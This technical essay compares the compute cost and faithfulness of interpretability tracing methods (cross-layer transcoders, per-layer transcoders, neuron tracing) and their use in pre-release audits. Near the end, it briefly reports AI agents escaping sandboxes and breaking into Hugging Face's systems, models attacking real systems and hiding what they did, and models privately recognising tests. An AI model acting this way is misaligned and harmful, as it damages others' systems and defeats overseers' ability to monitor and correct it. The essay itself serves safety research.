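The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" shows how this happens. The PLT graph contains a path of length seven of only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT graph replaces them with Copenhagen features in layer 1 that write directly to the later layers. This also removes a common point of failure. If the PLTs had not learned the Copenhagen feature for one of those layers, the chain would have had a gap, and a researcher might not have been able to trace it back to the input.

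With dense code, a CLT takes (L+3)/4 times as many FLOPs per feature as PLTs. The CLT therefore takes less compute overall if PLTs need more than (L+3)/4 times as many features to do the same job. If training tokens grow in proportion to the number of features, this threshold falls to √((L+3)/4), because extra PLT features also require extra tokens. The table shows how many PLT features take as much compute as one CLT feature.

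| Model | MLP layers | Same training tokens | Tokens in proportion to features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18L | 17 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| A 100-layer model | 100 | 25.8 | 5.1 |

In 18L, the extra decoders of a CLT feature would easily be worth the compute for a concept that the model repeats in seven layers, but they don't help with a concept that matters in only one. Ameisen and colleagues found features of both kinds, though most were somewhere in between, so it isn't obvious in advance which design will need less compute for a new model.

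Sparse kernels would change this calculation because they would leave most of the arithmetic in the encoder, which is the same size per feature in both designs. A CLT would then take less arithmetic than PLTs whenever the PLTs needed more features, though it would still need much more memory.

### Replications on open models

Anthropic's comparison used its own models, so the 2025 replications on open models are an important check. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally had better replacement scores than PLTs at the same sparsity, even with the same number of parameters. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B.

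Comparing a CLT with PLTs at equal parameter count is a demanding test for the CLT, because on GPT-2 the PLTs then have 3.75 times as many features. The two take about the same compute to train with dense code, and the PLTs would take more with sparse kernels.

Lindsey and colleagues describe PLTs as worse than CLTs, but "not dramatically worse" at the sparsity levels they cared about (a few hundred active features per token or fewer). A group that lacks the memory for a CLT can therefore still get useful graphs from PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues expect PLTs to give interesting results, and say that even graphs of raw neurons should be useful.

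These comparisons rely heavily on the replacement score, which tends to be higher when paths are shorter. A path can be short because the CLT has merged several copies of one feature, as in the Copenhagen example, or because the CLT has left out a step that the model takes, and the score doesn't show which.

### How a CLT can skip a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML in 2026, argues that CLTs are prone to leaving out steps in a model's computation. Its main experiment uses a toy model whose circuit the researchers built by hand, so they knew what a correct explanation should show.

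The toy model takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. It has to decide whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a is −1 and b is 1, then f is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

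$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If both pairs differ, the sum is 2 and i is 1. Otherwise, i is 0. The model therefore compares the pairs first and then combines the comparisons.

The researchers trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The second-layer PLT learned the correct second step, using only the first layer's results. But with enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT had no active features in its second layer. Its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly through their decoders for the second layer.

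Those features work like a lookup table. Four of them each activate on one of the four input combinations that make the answer true. Four others detect that a pair is equal and cancel the parts of the output that should be zero. An attribution graph based on this CLT would show the inputs determining the answer in a single step, without showing that the model compares the pairs first.

This matters when someone uses the graph to predict the effect of an intervention. If a researcher stops the first layer's results from reaching the second layer, the real model can no longer detect when the answer is true. But the CLT's graph predicts no change, because it has no connection between the two steps.

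### Why the sparsity penalty rewards shortcuts

A CLT is trained with a sparsity penalty on each active feature. Once a first-layer feature is active, using it to write to another layer adds little to the penalty, whereas activating a new feature in that layer adds much more.

The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors. One feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 has a combined length of √2, or 1.41. If the activations and the constant c are all 1, its penalty is tanh(1.41), or 0.89, while two separate features with one such vector each have a total penalty of 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52. Using one feature instead of two therefore reduces the penalty by about 40%.

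The researchers suggest adding up the lengths of the decoder vectors instead of combining the vectors, so that a feature is penalized more for writing to more layers. The table compares this change with applying tanh to each layer's vector separately.

| Penalty | One feature writing to two layers | Two features writing to one layer each |
|---|---|---|
| Current: combined length, then tanh | 0.89 | 1.52 |
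| Lengths added together, then tanh | 0.96 | 1.52 |
| Tanh for each layer's vector, then added | 1.52 | 1.52 |

By this calculation, the suggested change removes little of the advantage, because tanh levels off. In an early trial on CLTs for Qwen 3, the change also barely affected how unevenly active features were spread over the layers. The separate tanh penalty would treat the two cases equally, but it might also make the CLT less likely to merge genuine repeats such as the Copenhagen features.

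A lookup table needs many features, since each one covers only a few cases. But the penalty applies only to active features, so rarely used ones add almost nothing to it. The main limit is the total number of features, which suggests that larger CLTs could learn more shortcuts. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and found signs that larger CLTs were slightly less faithful. They didn't test whether shortcuts were the reason.

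Letting each feature write to only the next few layers, one of the proposals for reducing the compute that CLTs need, might also help here. A CLT then couldn't skip from the start of a deep model to the end, though it could still skip steps within those few layers.

### Evidence from real models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model in enough detail to repeat the toy experiment. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* instead looks for signs of the same problem in such models, and calls its evidence preliminary.

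The researchers trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 in nearly the same way, each with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The PLTs had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance probably came from the CLT's design rather than from GPT-2's activations.

In Lindsey and colleagues' CLTs, however, the number of active features rose with depth until the last few layers. These CLTs used a variant of TopK, which doesn't penalize decoder length and so should discourage extra decoders even less. So a crowded first layer isn't inevitable, and the GPT-2 result may depend on details of the training.

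The researchers also compared a public CLT for Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope PLTs on several dozen prompts. Features in the first two layers supplied nearly all of the positive contributions in the CLT graphs, whereas in the PLT graphs these contributions were spread fairly evenly across all layers. This doesn't show that the CLT skipped any steps, because a CLT that correctly merged repeated features would also rely more on early layers. The CLT and PLTs also came from different groups that used different training methods.

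One case study uses the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. The model continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The PLT graph contains two important groups of late features. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together, they make "sell" almost certain. In the CLT graph, the features that promote "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers, and the researchers found nothing corresponding to the verb-list group.

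The two graphs suggest different accounts of memorisation. According to the PLT graph, the model uses general grammar and adds a correction for the memorised text, whereas the CLT graph suggests that it looks up the memorised text and hardly uses general grammar.

Several tests suggest that the verb-list features are real. They were active in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model couldn't have memorised. So the model almost certainly represents something like a list of present-tense verbs, and the CLT missed it. But one example doesn't show that the sparsity penalty was responsible, because a CLT can miss a feature for many other reasons, such as being too small.

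The Dallas graph for Haiku is good evidence that CLTs don't always skip intermediate steps. It came from a CLT and still contained the Texas step, which interventions confirmed. A bias towards shortcuts might still have made the direct path from Dallas to Austin look more important than it is.

Ameisen and colleagues discuss this risk. In their Copenhagen example, the PLT graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the CLT graph doesn't. If the model really works that way, they say, the CLT is unfaithful to it. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* also concludes that CLTs can find interesting structure, but reports hints that different kinds of sparse replacement may break a mechanism down in different ways.

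Shortcuts are unusually easy for a CLT to learn in the toy model, because a lookup table for 16 inputs needs very few features. A real model has far too many possible inputs for a lookup table to cover them all, so the CLT may have to represent more of the intermediate steps. It is more likely to use a lookup table for common phrases and memorised text. A short path in a CLT graph is therefore weak evidence that the model's own path is short, particularly for text that occurs often in the training data.

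As a safeguard, researchers can also make a PLT graph of the same prompt. For a 26-layer model, training PLTs with the same number of features as the CLT adds only about 14% to the training compute. Reading a second graph takes much more human time, so researchers might do this only when their conclusion depends on how many steps the model took. If the graphs disagree, blocking the suspected intermediate step can help decide between them.

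### Tracing the model's own neurons

Neurons are part of the original model, so using them doesn't require a replacement model that could be unfaithful. Researchers have mostly avoided them because most are polysemantic and a large number are active at once. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 per token.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that only a few hundred of these neurons may matter for a given behaviour. They found this by changing both what they traced and how they measured its importance.

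Earlier comparisons often used the MLP layer's output as the neuron baseline. This output is a vector of d numbers, produced by multiplying the neurons' activations by a matrix. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages neurons to take on distinct roles, but nothing similar encourages individual entries of the output vector to be meaningful. When Arora and colleagues traced neuron activations instead of MLP outputs, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

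They also replaced integrated gradients, a common method that averages the results of several backward passes (ten in their setup), with RelP, which needs only one. Like an attribution graph, RelP freezes attention patterns and normalisation denominators, but it makes the neurons themselves approximately linear instead of replacing them with transcoder features.

In Llama, each neuron multiplies two numbers calculated from the residual stream. One of them, the gate, first goes through a function called SiLU, which multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1. RelP treats this factor as a constant. For example, if the gate is 2, the other number is 3 and the factor is 0.88, the neuron's activation is 2 × 0.88 × 3, or about 5.3. With the factor held constant, an ordinary gradient would attribute 5.3 to each number, for a total of 10.6. RelP halves both contributions so that they add up to the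 actual activation.

The whole procedure for one prompt is as follows.

1. Run the model and record every neuron's activation.
2. Run one backward pass from the sum of the five highest output scores. Multiply each neuron's gradient by its activation to get its total contribution, including its effects through later neurons.
3. Keep the neurons that contribute at least 0.5% of that sum.
4. Run further backward passes from the remaining neurons to calculate the edges between them. These passes don't go through other MLP layers, so each edge is a direct effect.

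The method takes little compute because of its second step. A single pass ranks all the neurons, so the code needs to calculate edges for only a few hundred of them. With transcoders, the first pass gives only direct effects, so finding a feature's total influence takes further passes.

### How well neuron circuits work

Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and evaluated them on 40 new pairs. To check whether a set of neurons was sufficient, they fixed all the others at their average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

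About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the preference, and fixing those neurons at their average values removed nearly all of it. With RelP, circuits of neurons did about as well as circuits of the same size made from sparse autoencoder features. Additional tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported the same conclusion.

These tests compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, so they don't show that neurons are as good as CLT features. Subject–verb agreement is also a simple behaviour with very regular test sentences. The circuit's edges were less sparse than its neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the method needed about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80% of the preference.

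The results seem to conflict with those of Ameisen and colleagues, who found that neurons did much worse than either kind of transcoder. But they tested neurons differently. They set every neuron below a certain activation to zero, because strong activations are often interpretable and weaker ones usually aren't. Removing the weaker activations damaged the model more than replacing its MLP layers with a transcoder did.

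Arora and colleagues point out that this is a poor test of neurons as a basis for circuits. How strongly a neuron activates may not reflect how much it affects the output. A fairer comparison would keep the same tracing method and replace only the CLT features with neurons. The two findings are still compatible, since a few hundred neurons may be enough to explain a behaviour even if many of them are active at levels where they are hard to interpret.

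Using neurons also lets researchers trace a newly fine-tuned model, or a series of training checkpoints, without adapting a transcoder to each one. The graph has no error nodes, because the neurons reproduce the MLP outputs exactly. However, RelP treats the SiLU factors as fixed, as it does attention patterns, so the graph doesn't show what made those factors large or small.

### What is lost in readability

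For the Dallas prompt, Arora and colleagues' method found 257 important neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They also excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand. From the 257, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those Anthropic had found in Haiku, although the model and the units of analysis differed.

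Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's answer as expected. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model name the state instead of the capital in most of a set of 50 similar questions.

Some neurons have clear and important roles, but the 23 selected neurons are only 9% of the circuit, and their descriptions often fit their groups loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". Someone who already knows the circuit can see why these neurons belong in their groups, but someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour would find it much harder to tell which part of a neuron's description was relevant.

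The usual way to interpret a neuron, by reading the passages where it is most active, also has limits. *ADAG* measured which earlier tokens contributed to the activations of 128 randomly chosen neurons per layer in Llama 3.1 8B. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of the contribution only in the first three layers. In later layers, an analyst who looks only at the nearby words could easily miss what activated the neuron. The test didn't include transcoder features, which might have the same problem.

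Arora and colleagues agree that a reasonably complete neuron circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, which is why they developed ADAG's automatic grouping and descriptions.

### How fast neuron tracing is

*ADAG* processed 10,000 prompts on Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four GPUs, or roughly 9 GPU-seconds per prompt. If the GPUs rent for the same price as H100s, each prompt costs less than a cent.

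Neuron tracing could probably be made much faster. For a 50-token prompt and 257 neurons, the backward passes should take about 0.4 seconds at half of an H100's peak speed. Arora and colleagues explain that their code runs these passes one after another, which leaves the GPU underused. A transcoder graph with 7,500 features would take about 12 seconds at the same speed. Neuron tracing therefore needs far less arithmetic per prompt, but current code achieves only part of the possible time saving.

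The saving in training is much larger. A CLT for Llama 3.1 8B with an expansion factor of 32, trained on 500 tokens per feature, would have about 300 billion parameters and take at least 2,100 H100-hours ($6,200) to train. PLTs with the same number of features and tokens would take about 240 H100-hours ($710). Tracing a prompt with neurons takes 9 seconds, so the CLT's training time would be enough to trace over 800,000 prompts.

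ADAG also repeats its analyses on Qwen3 32B, which has 64 layers. A CLT for that model with the same expansion factor would have about 1.8 trillion parameters. Neuron tracing needs only enough GPU memory for the model and its gradients, so it can be used on models for which few groups could train a CLT.

### Choosing between the three

A CLT can make up for its extra training cost if its graphs are quicker to read. On Llama 3.1 8B, the CLT would cost about $5,500 more to train than the PLTs. If it saved half an hour of work per prompt, at $60 an hour, it would recover the difference after about 180 prompts. If both training runs were as far below the ideal speed as Draye and colleagues' Llama run, it would need over 1,200 prompts. The half hour is a guess, because nobody has measured how much time shorter graphs save.

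Neurons are a sensible starting point for a small number of prompts or a model without a public transcoder. PLTs are a good choice when neurons are too hard to interpret or when the number of steps matters. A CLT is most useful to a group that expects to study many prompts on the same model and can check the important paths by intervention. In the table, the training costs are estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, and the path lengths and replacement scores each come from a single prompt on 18L.

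| | CLT | PLTs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | 2,100 H100-hours | 240 H100-hours | None |
| Cost per prompt | One backward pass per feature traced, with a default limit of 7,500 in circuit-tracer | The same per feature, but with more repeated features to trace | One pass to rank the neurons and about one for each neuron kept; roughly 9 GPU-seconds in *ADAG* |
| Graph size | Average path of 2.3 edges | Average path of 3.7 edges | 257 neurons for the Dallas prompt |
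| Fidelity | Replacement score of 0.61 | Replacement score of 0.37 | No reconstruction error; about 200 neurons preserve nearly all of subject–verb agreement |
| Known failures | Can skip intermediate steps | Repeats features over many layers; one missing feature can break a chain | Many neurons have several meanings; SiLU factors stay unexplained |

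## What tracing costs on large production models

Almost everything researchers outside AI companies know about how much compute tracing takes comes from models with a few billion parameters or fewer. The main published exception is Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### The Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 30 million features for Haiku. The largest run used about 16 billion tokens, or 533 per feature, from a mix of pretraining and fine-tuning data. The team judged that CLTs improved their graphs enough to justify the investment, and Anthropic used the method for nine case studies of Haiku's behaviour.

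Outsiders can't calculate how much compute this took, because Anthropic has published neither Haiku's dimensions nor the total. But the numbers of features and tokens are known, so the formula for dense training gives an answer for any assumed shape. Suppose that a model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. This shape is purely hypothetical, and Haiku may be much smaller. The same CLT would then take

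$$C \approx 3 F d\,(L+3)\,T = 3 \times (3\times10^{7}) \times 8{,}192 \times 83 \times (1.6\times10^{10}) \approx 10^{24}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

That is about 544,000 H100-hours at half of peak speed, or $1.6 million at a rental price of $2.95 an hour. The table shows how the estimate changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | FLOPs | H100-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 layers, width 8,192 | $9.8\times10^{23}$ | 544,000 | $1.6 million |
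| The same, but as far below the ideal speed as Draye and colleagues' Llama run | $9.8\times10^{23}$ | 3.6 million | $10.8 million |
| Gemma 2 9B's shape (42 layers, width 3,584) | $2.3\times10^{23}$ | 129,000 | $380,000 |
| 80 layers, width 8,192, with per-layer transcoders | $4.7\times10^{22}$ | 26,000 | $77,000 |
| 120 layers, width 16,384 | $2.9\times10^{24}$ | 1.6 million | $4.8 million |
| The same, with features and tokens scaled up to match | $2.6\times10^{25}$ | 14.5 million | $43 million |

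The last row keeps the expansion factor and tokens per feature the same as in the first row, which means 90 million features and 48 billion tokens. Sparse kernels could lower the total for the 80-layer shape to about $10^{22}$ FLOPs, including the compute to run the model. Ameisen and colleagues hadn't implemented these kernels, so the dense formula gives a better estimate of their run's compute.

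Even with sparse kernels, the CLT for the 80-layer model would have about 10 trillion parameters, compared with roughly 64 billion in the model itself. With 16-bit weights and the usual 32-bit Adam averages, its training state would take up 122 TB and fill the memory of more than 1,500 H100s. Storing the activations for 16 billion tokens would take another 42 petabytes.

Training this CLT would also take a larger share of pretraining compute than the one or two per cent in the Gemma 2 estimates. If a developer pretrained the 64-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, training the CLT would take about 17% as many FLOPs as pretraining. The share is larger mainly because the Haiku run used over five times as much text as the estimate for Gemma 2 9B.

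### The largest public transcoders

As of late 2026, the largest model with a CLT in circuit-tracer's list is OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The largest public CLT of known size is for a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. For comparison, the table includes Draye and colleagues' documented Llama run and Anthropic's private CLTs.

| Model | CLT features | CLT parameters | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | Unknown | Private |
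| 18L, Anthropic's research model | 10 million | Unknown | Private |
| Gemma 2 2B, larger CLT | 2.5 million | 84 billion | Public |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Draye and colleagues | 1.05 million | 20 billion | Documented training run |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | 10 billion | Public |
| Gemma 2 2B, smaller CLT | 426,000 | 14 billion | Public |

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 adds CLTs for Gemma 3 270M and 1B.

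A CLT for GPT-OSS 20B would be only 16% larger than one for Gemma 2 2B with the same number of features. This is because the size of a CLT depends on the model's depth and width, and GPT-OSS 20B has 24 layers and a width of 2,880. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its parameters are in alternative MLP blocks, and it uses only a few of these blocks for each token. Total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how hard a model is to cover with a CLT, particularly now that many large models are mixtures of experts.

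### Why Gemma Scope 2 stops at 1B

Gemma Scope 2 has only single-layer autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3 27B, the largest model it covers. Google could easily have afforded the compute to train a CLT. For a model with 62 layers and a width of 5,376, dense training with an expansion factor of 32 and 500 tokens per feature would take about $6\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, or $98,000 of rented H100 time. Google DeepMind also had working sparse kernels, which would reduce the compute to a small fraction of that.

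Memory is a better explanation. This CLT would have about 1.9 trillion parameters, while Google DeepMind describes all of Gemma Scope 2 as having over a trillion. Even without momentum, the CLT's training state would fill nearly 190 H100s, whereas a single-layer transcoder of the same width would fit on one GPU. At two bytes each, the finished weights would take up 3.7 TB, too much for the one GPU that most users of public transcoders have.

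Demand had also changed. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team now chooses problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress empirically. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda questioned how useful sparse autoencoders had been. He described a problem where it worked to simply subtract a model's activations on one prompt from those on another, which takes two forward passes.

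The team still trained CLTs for the small models, so it saw some use for them. Most likely, it could have found the hardware to train a CLT for the 27B model but no longer expected the results to justify the engineering work.

### A budget for examining one model

The 80-layer model can illustrate a full budget for training, graphs and analysts. The figures assume Haiku's average of 235 active features per token and an analyst paid $60 an hour.

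Computing a full graph for a 20-token prompt takes about 24 seconds on one H100 and costs two cents, compared with $120 for two hours of analysis.

Agent transcripts are much harder to trace because the compute for a full graph grows with the square of the transcript's length. A 100,000-token transcript would have 23.5 million active features, and its full graph would take up to $3\times10^{23}$ FLOPs, or nearly $500,000. Limiting the graph to 7,500 features reduces the cost to about $160. But an investigator would probably want to understand several of the agent's decisions, so the table assumes ten per transcript, with two hours of analysis for each. One full graph would cover all ten, while the capped approach uses a separate graph for each decision.

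| | 100 short prompts | 100 transcripts, capped graphs | 100 transcripts, full graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the CLT | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Computing graphs | $2 | $160,000 | $50 million |
| Analysts | $12,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Largest share | Training, 99% | Training, 85% | Graphs, 97% |

For short prompts, training is the largest cost until analysts have studied more than 13,000 of them. If only a quarter of the graphs yield a useful explanation, as Lindsey and colleagues estimated for Haiku, each explanation from the first 100 prompts costs about $64,000. For a small open model such as Gemma 2 2B, the $12,000 for analysts would be the largest cost even for a group that trained its own CLT.

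For transcripts, the cost depends on whether the graphs are capped. Code that skips unnecessary layers and positions could cut the cost of full graphs to roughly an eighth, or $6 million, but that is still far more than the training run cost. The edges of one full graph would also need about 2,200 TB of storage. In practice, researchers would have to use capped graphs, which would expand only 0.03% of the active features.

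The estimate of two hours per decision is also optimistic because it comes from short prompts. An analyst working on a transcript has to understand what the agent was doing before they can interpret a graph.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. If those transcripts were as long as the ones in the table, tracing ten decisions in each would take about 26,000 hours of analysis. Finishing in six eight-hour days would require more than 500 analysts, so investigators would have to choose a few transcripts to trace.

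A larger budget wouldn't have helped in this case, because METR couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't query it either. Henry didn't find the words "interpretability", "mechanistic" or "activation" in METR's 91-page report.

### Retraining for each new version

Training the CLT is the largest item in the short-prompt budget, and it recurs with every new model. Four versions a year, each with a new CLT and 100 short prompts, would cost $6.4 million for training and $48,000 for analysts.

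Developers may find the delay a bigger problem than the cost. The CLT for the 80-layer model would take 15 days to train on the roughly 1,500 H100s needed to hold it if they ran at half of peak speed, and over three months at the speed of Draye and colleagues' Llama run. For comparison, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and the one for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

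Checks before release can be even shorter. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour window for testing Claude Mythos Preview before making it available in the company's internal agentic tools, according to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the alignment assessment. Training the CLT within that window would require nearly 23,000 H100s.

A developer can avoid some of this cost by starting early. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training, so it could train a CLT on one of them and adapt it to the final version, much as Google DeepMind did for its chat models. If adapting a CLT took a tenth of the original compute, CLTs for four versions of the same base model would cost about $2.1 million instead of $6.4 million. A newly pretrained model would still need a new CLT, because nothing would make its internal directions match the old ones.

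### Attribution graphs in release checks

Anthropic has used attribution graphs on at least one frontier model before release. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that the company experimented with them in the alignment assessment, along with sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. So the compute required did not rule out some form of tracing on Opus 4.6. But the card describes the work as experimental, and an Anthropic risk report from around the same time lists the company's interpretability investigations as "exploratory" and as one line of evidence among several.

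Most evidence in the Opus 4.6 assessment came from observing the model's behaviour, including in automated audits, pilot use and outside testing. The interpretability work also included much more than attribution graphs. Researchers tested whether inhibiting the model's internal representations of being evaluated changed its behaviour. They compared its internals with those of another version, and looked at emotion-related features when the model struggled to settle on an answer.

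The same audit used a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the reconstruction accurate. During the Opus 4.6 audit, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

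An auditor can read these descriptions directly instead of labelling and grouping hundreds of features, which saves a lot of time. But training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful explanations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. They trained autoencoders for Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which suggests that Anthropic will pay to train a new tool for each model if the tool is useful enough.

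The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is simpler. Jacobians measure how small changes at one layer affect later computation. The J-lens averages them over many token positions to produce one matrix per layer that shows which concepts the model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave noisy results. The new version was better at finding the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning. A public demo runs on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

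The table compares how many numbers each tool would have to fit for the 80-layer model.

| Tool | Numbers to fit | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 10 trillion | Features and the direct effects between them |
| Per-layer transcoders | 490 billion | The same, usually with longer paths |
| Natural language autoencoder | 130 billion | A written description of one activation |
| J-lens | 5.4 billion | Concepts represented at each layer |
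| Difference between two prompts | 8,192 | One direction to detect or change |

Parameter counts don't capture all the compute required. Reinforcement learning, for example, requires generating a description for every activation used in training. Each tool below the transcoders still needs far less memory than a CLT, but doesn't show step by step how one concept leads to another. That is a reasonable trade for many release checks. An auditor checking whether a model represents its situation as a test needs to detect that representation, but may not need to trace how it arose.

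### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had changed direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the old agenda as an attempt to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. CLTs and attribution graphs belong to that agenda. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work it expects to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at different levels of abstraction.

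One of several reasons Lindsey gives is that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch problems, because newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. This makes tools that read activations directly more urgent.

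Another reason is a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI models attacked real systems or tried to hide what they had done. The team has recently spent much of its time helping investigators understand what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to build production monitors on it. Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

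These reasons concern urgency and what has worked, and compute is a separate issue. Even if training CLTs took no compute, their attribution graphs would still omit attention circuits, contain error nodes and take hours to read. But some of the difficulty does depend on how much compute a team uses, because larger CLTs reconstruct a model better. A production monitor also has to process enormous numbers of tokens, which a method that needs thousands of backward passes per prediction could never do.

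Google DeepMind's team made its own change a year earlier for similar reasons. In a passage Henry quotes, it wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, agents and long chains of thought. Capped graphs of long transcripts have this problem.

### The case for continuing circuit work

Some researchers think the field gave up on circuits because it chose the wrong units to study. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that a network's own neurons are readable, so researchers can study the network without first training a second model.

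Cammarata's argument begins with InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model whose confusing neurons helped persuade researchers that superposition was a serious problem. One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. He attributes the confusing late layers mainly to flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. He finds that with later architectural improvements, and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret. He also says researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

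Other researchers disagree. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work. Hilton's point holds even if Cammarata is right about neurons, because knowing what each neuron responds to only begins to explain what the billions of connections between them do.

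Two groups have since published more specific evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that neurons are sparse and predictable and have short, accurate descriptions. The team includes Cammarata, so this is not an independent check. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One Llama neuron responds to inputs that look unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes "John" for both.

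The practical results are more mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the base model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

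For the 80-layer model, using neurons would remove the $1.6 million training cost and leave little more than the $12,000 for analysts in the short-prompt budget. If 300 neurons were enough to explain a decision in a 100,000-token transcript, tracing them would take about two H100-hours and cost $6, compared with $160 for a capped transcoder graph. But Arora and colleagues found circuits of a few hundred neurons only for short prompts, and a decision that draws on a long transcript could easily involve many more.

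Companies are showing some interest in this approach. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.
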